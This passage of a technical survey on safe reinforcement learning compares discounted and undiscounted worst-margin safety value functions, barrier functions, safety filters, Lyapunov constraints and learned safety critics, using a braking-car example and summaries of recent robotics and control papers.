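- Any policy that avoids actions labeled 1 does so.
- No action sequence can enter $C$ from outside.

The last condition limits the number of solutions, but the car example shows that several can remain. Let $C$ contain every state with $d\ge 1$ except (1, 2). From each state in $C$, the driver can stay in $C$ by braking. No state outside $C$ leads into it, because the car never moves backward and a car at (1, 2) must leave distance 1 on its next move. Labeling an action safe exactly when it leads into $C$ therefore solves the equation. This solution is equivalent to placing the wall one unit too close, and it wrongly rejects (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). On a longer road, moving the imaginary wall two or three units closer could give further solutions.

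If the car could reverse from (0, 0) to (1, 0), this solution would fail. Reversing would lead into $C$, so the equation would require a label of 0 for that action, and (0, 0) would then belong to $C$ too. So if every safe state in a system can be reached from every other, the only solutions are the true one and the one that labels everything unsafe. Castellano and colleagues call the sets in their theorem "maximal" because the system cannot enter them from outside, but as the misplaced wall shows, such a set need not be the largest safe set.

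### Learning without a discount

Castellano and colleagues designed an algorithm to avoid the only useless solution. It needs some state-action pairs known in advance to be safe, such as small movements near a resting position or recordings of a trusted controller. The algorithm first trains a network to label these pairs 0, then repeats the following steps.

1. Run episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network currently labels safe, and store every transition.
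2. Compute a label for each stored transition from the right-hand side of the binary equation, using the network's own output at the next state. Add those with a label of at least 1/2 to the unsafe data.
3. Train the network as a classifier until it labels all the safe and unsafe data correctly.
4. Recompute the unsafe labels, since the network that produced them has changed. If it no longer predicts them all correctly, train again. Otherwise, collect more episodes.

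Unlike temporal-difference learning, this procedure continues until the labels agree across the whole dataset. The known-safe pairs are the only training data labelled safe, and the authors found that including them helped keep the network from classifying everything as unsafe.

They tested the method on an inverted pendulum with five possible torques, counting a fall past the horizontal as a failure. The known-safe data were a small grid of states and actions near the upright position. For comparison, they trained a discounted worst-margin critic with $\gamma=0.9999$. Over five runs, their method caused fewer failures during training, and its final policy was safe in nearly every episode. The discounted critic's policies were safe in every episode only when they were limited to actions with values well above the nominal threshold of zero, and these policies chose from a narrower range of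 actions.

This is encouraging evidence from one problem with two physical variables. It doesn't isolate the effect of removing the discount, because the two methods also used different loss functions and explored differently. The theorem covers only exact solutions, while a network is consistent at most on the transitions it was trained on.

He and colleagues use a different way to avoid over-cautious solutions. Their training loss has one term for the mismatch between the two sides of the equation and another, with weight $\rho$, that rewards safer values. The second term pushes the network toward the largest solution, but it also introduces a bias. For the parked car at (1, 0), minimizing

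$$(\min\{1,Q\}-Q)^2-\rho Q$$

gives $Q=1+\rho/2$ instead of 1. The error is on the optimistic side, so a large weight could make a doomed state near the boundary look safe. In their vehicle-control study, He and colleagues trained both with and without a discount, and both versions were numerically stable. The lack of a guarantee does not mean that undiscounted learning always fails.

### Discounting the worst margin

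The most common remedy is to build a discount into the equation. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the version that most later work uses. Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, write it in both forms:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)g(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{g(s),\max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\},$$

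$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)g(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{g(s),\max_{a'}Q(f(s,a),a')\Big\}.$$

With $\gamma$ as the probability of continuing, as before, the score is the present margin if the episode stops now, and otherwise the smaller of the present margin and the value of what follows. Only the second part contains the unknown values, and $\gamma$ multiplies it, so the update is a contraction. Rao and colleagues prove this for the action values of a fixed policy, and *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) does so for the best policy too. In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) use the action form to train the safety critic for simulated quadrotors and a fixed-wing aircraft.

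The price of uniqueness is that the single solution is no longer the worst margin. Consider a state that has a margin of 5 but is already doomed, with a best next value of −0.1. At $\gamma=0.9$ its discounted value is

$$0.1\times 5+0.9\times(-0.1)=0.41,$$

so it looks safe. At $\gamma=0.99$ the value is −0.049, and the sign is right again. The switch comes at $\gamma=5/5.1$, or about 0.98.

When failure is distant, $\gamma$ must be even higher for the value to be negative, because each step before the failure mixes in some of the current margin. Suppose a doomed system keeps a margin of 5 for 20 steps and then fails with a margin of −1. Its discounted value is $5-6\gamma^{20}$, which is still positive at $\gamma=0.99$.

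| $\gamma$ | Margin 5, next value −0.1 | Margin 5 for 20 steps, then −1 | Updates to cut an error to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 4.27 | 44 |
| 0.99 | −0.049 | 0.09 | about 460 |
| 0.999 | −0.095 | −0.88 | about 4,600 |
| 0.9999 | −0.099 | −0.99 | about 46,000 |

An exact solution of the undiscounted equation may be too cautious. Discounting can cause the more dangerous error of being too permissive. It mixes in a share of the present margin, which is never below the minimum it is mixed with, so the discounted value is never lower than the true one. The discounted value therefore accepts every safe state, along with some from which a violation is unavoidable.

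The distortion can also change the order of actions. Suppose that at $\gamma=0.99$ one action leads to the system that fails after 20 steps, and another leads to a state whose margin stays at exactly 0 forever. The next state has a value of 0.09 under the first action and 0 under the second, which is safe, so a policy that picks the highest-scoring action picks the one that leads to failure.

Raising the acceptance threshold above zero compensates for some of this optimism, but Castellano and colleagues point out that no simple rule connects the threshold to $\gamma$. In the example above, any threshold high enough to reject the doomed option also rejects the safe one.

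### Raising the discount factor during training

The discounted value approaches the true one as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so practitioners usually start with a low $\gamma$, for fast and stable learning, and raise it during training. The estimates learned at each setting are the starting point for the next. This approach is limited because, as the table shows, the contraction weakens as the discounted value becomes more accurate.

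Approximation errors make matters worse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, cite a standard bound for updates that contract by a factor $\beta$. If each update of the values has an error of at most $\delta$, and the policy always acts on the current values without further error, the value of the resulting policy can end up as far from the optimum as

$$\frac{2\beta\delta}{(1-\beta)^2}.$$

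The error bound is $180\delta$ at $\beta=0.9$ and $19{,}800\delta$ at $\beta=0.99$. Actual errors may be far smaller, but the bound is too loose to be of much use at the values of $\beta$ needed for accuracy.

### New operators from 2026

Several papers from 2026 try to escape this trade-off. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount each margin by how far in the future it lies, instead of mixing in the present one. They prove their results for reaching a target and state that avoiding failure is analogous. In discrete steps, the version for avoiding failure is

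$$V(s)=\max_\pi\min_{t\ge0}\gamma^t g(s_t)=\min\Big\{g(s),\,\gamma\max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

Multiplying a number by $\gamma^t$ never changes its sign, so a state has a negative value exactly when failure is unavoidable. The update still contracts, because $\gamma$ multiplies the next value. At $\gamma=0.9$, the doomed state with margin 5 and next value −0.1 now has the value −0.09, which is correctly negative.

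This operator loses the size of the margin. From a state that can stay safe forever, the discounted margins shrink toward zero, so every safe state has a value of exactly 0. A failure with margin −1 that lies 100 steps away gives a value of about −0.00003 at $\gamma=0.9$. The sign is exact in theory, but a network would have to distinguish that number from zero. A finite horizon avoids part of the problem, because the margins of safe states then shrink only by a limited factor. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) offers the same kind of discount as an option within a finite horizon, to give the learner a denser signal.

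*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an action value that keeps the correct set of states under discounting. The action value is a reward of 1 for first arriving safely in a chosen base set, discounted by the time taken, and a path that fails first gets 0. Discounting lowers the value of a later arrival but keeps it above 0, so the set of successful states stays the same. In this formulation all failures share the value 0, and late arrivals are hard to tell from them because their values are close to 0.

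Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, use two parameters to separate stability from accuracy. To update a state's value under a fixed policy, they draw a random number of steps $n$, whose average is $1/(1-\lambda)$, and record the worst margin over those steps. With probability $\delta^n$, they also include the current estimate for the state reached at the end. The update contracts by a factor equal to the average of $\delta^n$, which is about 0.5 when both parameters are 0.99. The fixed point is exact only in the limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1, and for smaller $\lambda$ it is too optimistic.

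They compared the method with Fisac's equation on a humanoid robot, with $\gamma$ raised from 0.9 to 0.99. On flat ground in simulation, the discounted critic labeled 49% of the states that led to a failure as safe, compared with 0.2% for the new method. With balls thrown at a real robot, the figures were 72% and 31%. Most of the gain seems to come from looking many steps ahead. With $\lambda=0$, which looks only one step ahead, the new method mislabeled 47% of such states in the flat-ground simulation. The experiment is therefore better evidence of slow one-step learning than of the distortion caused by discounting.

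A finite horizon can also remove the need for a discount. The parked car's equation had many solutions because it defined the car's value in terms of itself. If the value also depends on the time remaining, the value with ten steps left depends on the value with nine left, and so on down to zero, where the value is the present margin. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* relies on this to train without a discount.

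Lee and colleagues work backward through time in a similar way, in a setting where time and motion are continuous. In each time slice they blend the value from the following slice, which they have already computed, with the current slice's value at a nearby state. The weight on the unknown value is

$$\beta=\frac{\Delta t_{\text{time}}}{\Delta t_{\text{space}}+\Delta t_{\text{time}}},$$

where the two step sizes set the spacing of the slices and the distance to the nearby state. The update contracts by $\beta$, which is 1/2 when the steps are equal, and the solution approaches the true undiscounted value as both steps shrink. Halving only the second step raises $\beta$ to 2/3, so some tension between accuracy and stability remains. The method also needs known dynamics, and its answer covers only the chosen horizon.

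### Which problems depend on choosing V or Q

Switching between state values and action values fixes hardly any of these problems. When outcomes are deterministic, each solution for $Q$ corresponds to a solution for $V$. Taking the best action value in each state converts $Q$ to $V$, and looking one step ahead converts $V$ back to $Q$. The false solution $V=-2$ therefore corresponds to the false solution $Q=-2$, and if a discounted state value has the wrong sign at a doomed state, the best discounted action value there has the wrong sign too.

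The choice between $V$ and $Q$ affects how one can apply the remedies. For the best achievable value, the $V$ update requires the outcome of every action, but a logged transition records only the outcome of the action taken, which is all the $Q$ update requires. This difference disappears for a fixed policy, which is why Chen and colleagues can learn a state value without a model.

Knowing that (1, 1) is a safe state is enough to label it for $V$, but labeling its actions for $Q$ also requires knowing which of them are safe.

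## Safety values of states, and the model needed to choose actions with them

A safety value function for states assigns a value to each state. For the car, this value is the best achievable worst margin, and a table of twelve cells holds the values up to distance 3. The maximal safe set is every cell with a value of at least 0.

| Speed | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
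| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

An engineer can inspect the map of safety values before the car moves, and a monitor can sound an alarm when the value gets low. If there are more than two state variables, a plot has to show slices of the map, with the other variables held fixed.

But the map doesn't tell the driver what to do. The value of 1 at (1, 1) gives no hint that accelerating is fatal. To find that out, one has to work out that accelerating leads past the wall and read the value there, which is −1. Even the fallback policy, which takes the safest action available, depends on this lookahead. *CrossSafe* defines it as

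$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(s)=\arg\max_a V(f(s,a)),$$

where $f$ is the dynamics.

### Barrier functions

Control theory has a standard way to turn a function of the state into a rule for actions. A barrier function $h$ has to meet two conditions. It must be negative in every failure state, and in every state where $h(s)\ge 0$ there must be an action for which

$$h(f(s,a))\ge\beta(h(s)).$$

Here $\beta$ is an increasing function with $\beta(0)=0$ and $\beta(r)\le r$. A common choice is $\beta(r)=\rho r$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. An agent that starts with $h\ge 0$ and always picks an action that meets the inequality never fails. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) points out that when $\beta(r)=\rho r$, such an agent keeps $h$ at or above $\rho^k h(s_0)$ after $k$ steps.

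Suppose $h$ is the car's worst margin and $\rho=1/2$. At (3, 1) the value is 3, so the next value must be at least 1.5. Coasting leads to a value of 2, which is enough. Accelerating leads to (1, 2), where the value is 0, so the rule forbids it even though the car could still stop in time. A smaller $\rho$ lets the car approach the wall faster. With $\rho=1$ the value must never fall, so a parked car could never set off.

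The distance to the wall is not a barrier function, because at (0, 2) it is 0 and every action makes it negative. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the optimal worst-margin value is a barrier function for any permitted $\beta$. By the worst-margin recursion, a state's value cannot exceed the value at the best next state. The fallback policy therefore never lowers the value, and it satisfies the barrier condition in every safe state. The result also holds when an adversary picks the worst disturbance after seeing each action. This result matters because hand-designed barriers often cover only part of the maximal safe set.

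A safety filter built on a barrier changes the task policy's action as little as possible:

$$a=\arg\min_{a'}\|a'-a_{\text{task}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(f(s,a'))\ge\beta(h(s)).$$

One can try each action when there are only three, but the search can be hard when actions are continuous. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) notes that doing this search efficiently still requires control-affine dynamics, in which the action enters linearly.

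The problem is easiest in continuous time. Control-affine dynamics then have the form $\dot x=F(x)+G(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, and the barrier condition limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\nabla h\cdot F(x)+\nabla h\cdot G(x)\,u\ge-\kappa(h(x)),$$

where $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0)=0$. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this form is so popular. The left side is linear in $u$, so finding the closest permitted action is a quadratic program, a type of optimization that computers solve fast enough to control a robot.

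Suppose the car can change its speed at any rate $u$ between −1 and 1. Under full braking it travels a further $v^2/2$ before stopping, so its worst margin is $h=d-v^2/2$. Since $\dot d=-v$ and $\dot v=u$, the margin changes at the rate $-v-vu$. With $\kappa(h)=h$, the condition for a moving car becomes

$$u\le\frac{h}{v}-1.$$

At distance 3 and speed 2, $h$ is 1 and the limit is −0.5. If the driver wants to coast, the filter brakes at half strength. As $h$ falls to 0, the limit approaches −1, which is full braking.

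Real controllers update their actions at intervals, so the continuous-time condition is only approximately right between updates. Yang and colleagues bound the error for a simple system in which the controller sets the velocity directly. The error approaches zero as the interval shrinks. They consider intervals of 0.01 seconds or less, which are typical of physics simulators, to be short enough.

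### Switching to the fallback policy

The least-restrictive filter leaves the task policy alone until its next action would lead to a doomed state:

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(f(s,a_{\text{task}}))\ge 0\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At (2, 1) it allows coasting, which leads to a value of 1, and replaces accelerating, which leads to a value of −1. When the dynamics are unknown, a learned model can predict the next state. In one of its two modes, the filter in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) predicts the robot's next state with a learned world model and then checks the best value available there.

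A simpler version checks $V$ only at the current state and switches to the fallback policy when $V$ reaches zero. This is safe in continuous time, because the controller can react exactly when the state reaches the boundary. With discrete steps, the state can jump across the boundary between checks. At (2, 1), $V$ is 2, well above zero, so the simpler filter lets the driver accelerate to (0, 2). The fallback policy then takes over, but no action can keep the car safe.

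Engineers often respond by switching at some positive value. The car's value can fall by at most 3 in one step, so switching whenever $V$ is below 3 is safe. But that rule also keeps a car parked at (2, 0), where no single action is dangerous. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, instead calculates which states could reach a doomed state within one control interval under the worst possible action, and switches only there. For the car, this set includes (2, 1) but not (2, 0). The filter still brakes at (2, 1) even when the driver only wants to coast, because its switching rule doesn't depend on the proposed action.

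Borquez tested this on a simulated car that moved at constant speed among four obstacles, with a task controller that ignored them. Each control interval had 100 runs.

| Control interval | Safe runs, original boundary | Safe runs, expanded boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 |

The expansion helps a lot, but 14% to 33% of runs still failed, even though the filter had an exact model and the exact state. The paper's safety proof assumes that the fallback policy works from any state outside the original boundary. That is true when the fallback can adjust its action continuously, but in these runs it too had to hold each action for a whole interval. Borquez acknowledges this gap and suggests computing the safe set directly in discrete time.

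Intervening late also leaves little room for error in a learned value. Oh and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot under adversarial pushes of up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in 16% of trials with no filter, in 38% with a least-restrictive filter and in all 50 trials with a filter based on the barrier condition. The least-restrictive filter also switched back and forth so often that the robot made little progress. The barrier filter used a state-action barrier, but it probably succeeded because it intervened earlier and more gently, which a state barrier with a good model could also do. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) also describes least-restrictive intervention as abrupt, and uses the barrier condition to set how strongly the filter acts near the boundary.

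### Barriers from ordinary value functions

A barrier does not have to come from the worst-margin equation. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, obtain one from ordinary reinforcement learning with deterministic dynamics. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every safe step, and failure ends the episode. Under the best policy, a state from which the agent can stay safe forever has the value $1/(1-\gamma)$. A doomed state that allows $k$ more safe steps has the value

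$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, a safe state has a value of 100, and a doomed state with ten safe steps left has a value of about 9.6. If no doomed state has more than ten safe steps left, any threshold $R$ between these two values gives a barrier function $h=V-R$. Tan and colleagues used 50. That threshold would fail in a system where a doomed state can have 69 safe steps left, because the value of such a state is slightly more than 50.

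The wide gap allows for some learning error. In the ten-step example, a suitable threshold exists as long as the learned value is within about 45 of the true value in every state. Testing a sample of states cannot establish that the error is this small in all of them.

The exact value is also limited because it is 100 in every safe state. The barrier condition then permits every action that leads to a safe state, whatever $\rho$ is, so the filter intervenes no more gently than a least-restrictive filter. The worst margin, by contrast, falls as the car gets closer to danger.

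Tan and colleagues propose two measures for judging a learned barrier. Validity is the fraction of sampled states in which the function meets both barrier conditions, and coverage is the fraction that it labels safe. Both measures are necessary because a function that labels every state unsafe has perfect validity but zero coverage. They tested several network designs on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole. The table shows averages over five training runs for two of the designs.

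| Network | Return (maximum 500) | Validity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted output | 493 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Output limited to possible values | 500 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

Both networks learned to balance the pole almost perfectly, but one violated a barrier condition in about half of the sampled states. Task performance is therefore poor evidence that a value function can serve as a barrier. Tan and colleagues also used their barriers to filter random actions, but even the best design did not prevent every failure.

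Whether an action keeps $h$ high enough also depends on the dynamics, which determine where the action leads. Tan and colleagues accept that a formal proof is impossible if the dynamics are a complete black box. They trained action values $Q$ and took $V$ as the maximum of $Q$ over actions, so their filter could check $Q$ directly instead of predicting the next state.

### A certificate for expected cost

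Barrier functions suit limits that must hold at every step. For the expected-cost limit of a CMDP, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a Lyapunov function, a concept from the study of stability in physical systems. Their method starts from a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that already respects the limit $b$. The Lyapunov function $L$ is a nonnegative function of the state that is zero at the end of an episode and satisfies

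$$L(s)\ge c(s)+\sum_a\pi_B(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)L(s'),\qquad L(s_0)\le b.$$

One can think of $L(s)$ as the budget for future costs at $s$. The inequality requires this budget to cover the present cost and the expected budget at the next state. Any other policy that satisfies the same inequality in every state has an expected total cost of at most $L(s_0)$, which is at most $b$. This turns the single limit on the whole episode into a separate limit in each state, each linear in the action probabilities.

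If $L$ is exactly the baseline's cost value, it leaves no room for a policy with higher expected costs. Chow and colleagues therefore spread the unused budget over the episode, as an allowance $\epsilon$ for each step:

$$\epsilon=\frac{b-V_c^{\pi_B}(s_0)}{\mathbb{E}[T]},$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode under the baseline. The limit on a new policy $\pi$ in state $s$ is then

$$\sum_a\big[\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_B(a\mid s)\big]Q_L(s,a)\le\epsilon,$$

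where $Q_L(s,a)=c(s)+\epsilon+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)L(s')$.

Suppose the baseline driver crashes in 2% of trips, the limit is 5%, and a trip takes ten steps on average. The allowance is then 0.003 per step. In a state where the baseline always brakes and $Q_L$ is 1 higher for accelerating than for braking, the new policy may accelerate with probability at most 0.003. The policy can still randomize because the limit applies to the average over actions, whereas a cap on each action's value may prevent this.

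Chow and colleagues then improve the policy within these limits, make the result the new baseline and repeat. If the calculations are exact, every policy stays within the limit and none performs worse than the one before, although the process may stop before reaching the best policy.

Computing $Q_L$ from $L$ requires the transition probabilities, so $L$ alone is again not enough to choose an action. When the probabilities are unknown, Chow and colleagues learn two action values from data, one for future cost and one for the number of steps remaining, and combine them into an estimate of $Q_L$. In their experiments, an agent crossed a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles, and 5% of its moves did not go as intended. Once the versions that learn from data found a safe policy, their later policies stayed safe. Methods that put a weight on cost exceeded the cost limit more often. The formal guarantee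 does not cover the learning versions because their networks only approximate the values.

### Repairing a state value while a robot runs

A learned value function may be right in almost every state but wrong in a few dangerous ones, or it may become wrong when a new obstacle appears. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues correct such a function during operation in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026). They start from the existing values instead of solving the whole problem again, and apply a continuous-time version of the worst-margin update on a grid of states.

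The RefineCBF algorithm updates the entire grid and can enlarge or shrink the safe set. The HJ-Patch algorithm only lowers values, and only near the boundary of the safe set. When it lowers the value of a state, it checks the neighboring states next, and it stops when no more values need to change.

In the car example, such a repair can be as small as changing the value of one state. Suppose the initial function is the distance to the wall, which wrongly classifies (0, 2) as safe. Lowering the value there to −1 is enough to correct the safe set, but not all the values inside the set are correct. At (1, 2) the function still gives 1, while the best action leads to a value of 0, so the barrier condition fails for every positive $\rho$. A filter that uses a patched function may therefore need a looser barrier condition.

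If either algorithm converges, the result is a safe value function. HJ-Patch and a more cautious variant of RefineCBF also guarantee that, between changes in the environment, no update adds to the set of states wrongly labeled safe. Neither algorithm can protect a robot from an obstacle that appears when the robot can no longer avoid it.

In simulation, a wheeled robot discovered obstacles with a limited-range sensor. Recomputing the values from scratch was too slow to prevent collisions. Keeping a separate value function for each obstacle and taking the smallest value also failed, because a robot may be able to avoid either of two obstacles but not both. HJ-Patch kept the robot safe in nine of ten runs on an ordinary processor, and a communication delay may explain the one failure. RefineCBF needed a graphics processor to update the values fast enough. Tonkens and colleagues also tested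 the approach on real ground robots and quadcopters, with new obstacles and wind.

The repairs rely on known, control-affine dynamics, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Grid methods usually become impractical at about six state variables, whereas the four-legged robot that Oh and colleagues simulated has 36.

### What a state value saves, and when the savings last

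A state value has fewer inputs than an action value. For that four-legged robot, $V$ takes 36 numbers, while $Q$ takes the same 36 plus 12 for the action. A state value is also easier to inspect, since one can plot it or check it on a grid without adding a dimension for every motor.

A state value function can also be learned from less varied data, because records of one safe action are enough to show that a state is safe. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) uses this to learn a barrier from recorded data without a dynamics model. An ordinary average of the recorded outcomes would describe the policy that produced the data, so the method fits an expectile, an average that gives more weight to the safest outcomes. It never has to estimate the value of an action that is missing from the data.

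Finally, a state value can remain correct after some changes to the actuators, because the best achievable $V$ depends on the actions only through the set of next states they can produce. If a mechanic swaps a car's brake and accelerator pedals, every state value in the car's map stays correct. A table of action values would list each pedal's values under the other pedal, but a filter that uses $V$ needs only a model of the new dynamics.

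This does not hold for every change. If the brakes in the continuous version of the car lose half their strength, the stopping distance doubles from $v^2/2$ to $v^2$. At distance 3 and speed 2, the true worst margin then drops from 1 to −1, so the old map marks a state as safe when a crash is unavoidable. Stronger brakes are harmless because the old map then only underestimates the margin. Tonkens and colleagues draw the same distinction, and their more cautious algorithm shrinks the safe set first whenever the actuators get weaker.

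Most of these advantages disappear when the dynamics are unknown. A state value learned without a model can still raise an alarm or trigger a separately learned fallback policy. But to compare actions with such a value, the agent has to learn a model. Like $Q$, the model takes the state and the action as inputs, but it has to predict a whole state instead of one number. Tayal and colleagues learn their barrier without a model, but their filter needs a learned model to choose actions. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also pairs a learned barrier with learned dynamics, and the barrier condition it can guarantee for the real system depends on the model's error.

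The objection is strongest when the dynamics could take any form. If the log contains no accelerating at (1, 1), an unrestricted model's prediction of where that action leads is a guess, just as a $Q$ network's estimate of the action's value is. Knowing the form of the dynamics can remove the guesswork. Suppose the engineer knows that an action changes the car's speed in proportion to the pedal setting. A model of that form, fitted to records of braking and coasting, can then predict that accelerating would take the car past the wall, and the filter can reject the action without anyone having tried it.

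## Safety values of actions, and screening actions without a model

A filter that uses state values has to predict where an action leads before it can judge the action. With action values, the filter can skip the prediction. For the worst margin, the two checks on a proposed action $a$ are

$$V(f(s,a))\ge 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad Q(s,a)\ge 0.$$

The first check requires the dynamics $f$ every time the controller acts, while the second requires only the state, the action and the learned function, which already accounts for the action's effect. During training, each recorded transition includes the next state $s'$, and the update moves $Q(s,a)$ toward $\min\{g(s),\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\}$. For example, the learned value of accelerating at (1, 1) is −1 because cars that accelerated there hit the wall.

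The same function gives the fallback policy, $\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$, and the state value, $\max_a Q(s,a)$. Because the check evaluates the proposed action, it detects the jump from (2, 1) to (0, 2), which a check of the current state's value misses.

### Critics that predict failure

In 2020, two groups working at the same time trained neural networks to screen actions by their risk of failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, called their method Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL). The agent first practices an easier task where failures do little harm, for example in a simulator. It then learns the real task while the safety critic screens its actions. The critic estimates the discounted probability of failure. If $I(s)$ is 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere, the training target for a recorded transition is

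$$y=I(s)+(1-I(s))\,\gamma\,Q(s',a').$$

To choose an action, the agent draws several candidates from its task policy, discards those with a value above a limit $\epsilon$, and picks one of the rest, favoring those the task policy prefers. If no candidate passes, it takes the one with the lowest value.

The next action $a'$ in the target comes from the screened policy. Records from early training contain a lot of reckless behavior, and a critic trained as if that behavior would continue would reject even cautious actions. In the earlier example, the risk of coasting at (2, 1) disappears once the driver stops accelerating at (1, 1). Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recent episodes in which the screen was active. During practice, the agent also seeks out actions with values just below the limit, to learn where the boundary lies.

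The SQRL experiments used three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent could reach its goal over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way around, and it fell into the lava only 1% of the time while learning. In the second, a four-legged robot practiced walking at 0.3 m/s and then learned to walk at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as an agent without a safety critic. In the third, a robotic hand learned to turn a cube and dropped it less often than with any other method tested, although the agent without a critic did the task better. The limit controlled how much risk the agent took. In the first task, the agent walked around the pits when the limit was 0.05 and between them when it was 0.2.

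The safety proof for SQRL makes three strong assumptions: the critic is exact, the practice data cover everything the agent meets later, and every state that has not failed offers a safe action. The braking car violates the last assumption at (0, 2). Discounting also weakens the guarantee, because the proof limits the discounted probability of failure. At $\gamma=0.9$, a certain failure 30 steps away has a value of about 0.04, which is within a 5% limit.

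Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, did without the practice phase. Their critic has to screen actions while it is still learning, so they make it overestimate risk on purpose. They add the following term to the usual temporal-difference loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{data},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

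Minimizing this term lowers the estimated risk of recorded actions and raises that of actions the current policy would choose. The two effects cancel where the policy chooses the same actions as in the data, so the estimated risk rises mainly for unfamiliar actions. For example, if the log contains braking and coasting at (1, 1) but no accelerating, and the policy has begun to favor accelerating, the term raises the estimated risk of accelerating.

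In the basic version of the screen, the agent redraws actions from its policy until one has a value of at most $\epsilon$. In practice, it draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest value among those that pass, or the lowest overall if none passes. Taken literally, this rule always selects the action with the lowest value of the 100, so $\epsilon$ has no effect.

The limit itself changes during training:

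$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\,(\chi-\hat V).$$

Here $\chi$ is the failure probability allowed per episode and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the latest batch of episodes. With $\gamma=0.99$, an allowance of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, $\epsilon$ is 0.0002. The factor $1-\gamma$ spreads the unused allowance over roughly 100 steps. If recent failures exceed the allowance, $\epsilon$ is negative and no action can pass, because a valid probability is never negative.

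Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: two in navigation, two in which a robot arm pushes a block, and one in which a four-legged robot walks. The method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, with similar or better task performance. But even with $\chi=0$, the agent failed quite a few times at first, because the critic starts out inaccurate and the environment only signals a failure once it has happened.

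Both methods depend on the task policy to propose a safe action. Suppose the car is at (1, 2), where only braking is safe, and the task policy brakes there 1% of the time. Then there is a 37% chance that 100 draws include no braking. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2021) avoids this dependence by training a separate recovery policy. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary et al., 2024) describes Recovery RL as combining a safety critic with the task and recovery policies so that the agent can learn safely without compromising its task performance.

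Screening by predicted risk also suits problems in which the controller can't observe the full state. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to insulin dosing. At the same glucose reading, one dose can be safe and another dangerous, and the controller can't observe when the patient has eaten. A network uses recent readings and doses to predict the risk that each possible dose will soon lead to a violation. The controller discards doses whose predicted risk exceeds a limit and picks the best of the rest, using more pessimistic estimates of their value as the risk rises.

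In a simulator with 10 virtual patients per age group, adults spent 82.0% of a two-week test in the target glucose range, the best result among the methods compared. Two other safe-learning methods caused fewer low readings in adults but many more high ones. Each decision took 4.4 milliseconds, compared with 61.9 for a planner that tracked the probabilities of hidden states. But the predictor covers only a short period ahead, so it can miss an action whose harm comes later.

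### A reward that separates safe states from doomed ones

Sue and colleagues wanted a filter that standard Q-learning software could train, so they built the safety requirement into a reward. Each step outside the failure set earns between 0 and 1, with more for a greater distance from failure. Entering the failure set at step $t$ of an episode brings a penalty of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^t(1-\gamma)}.$$

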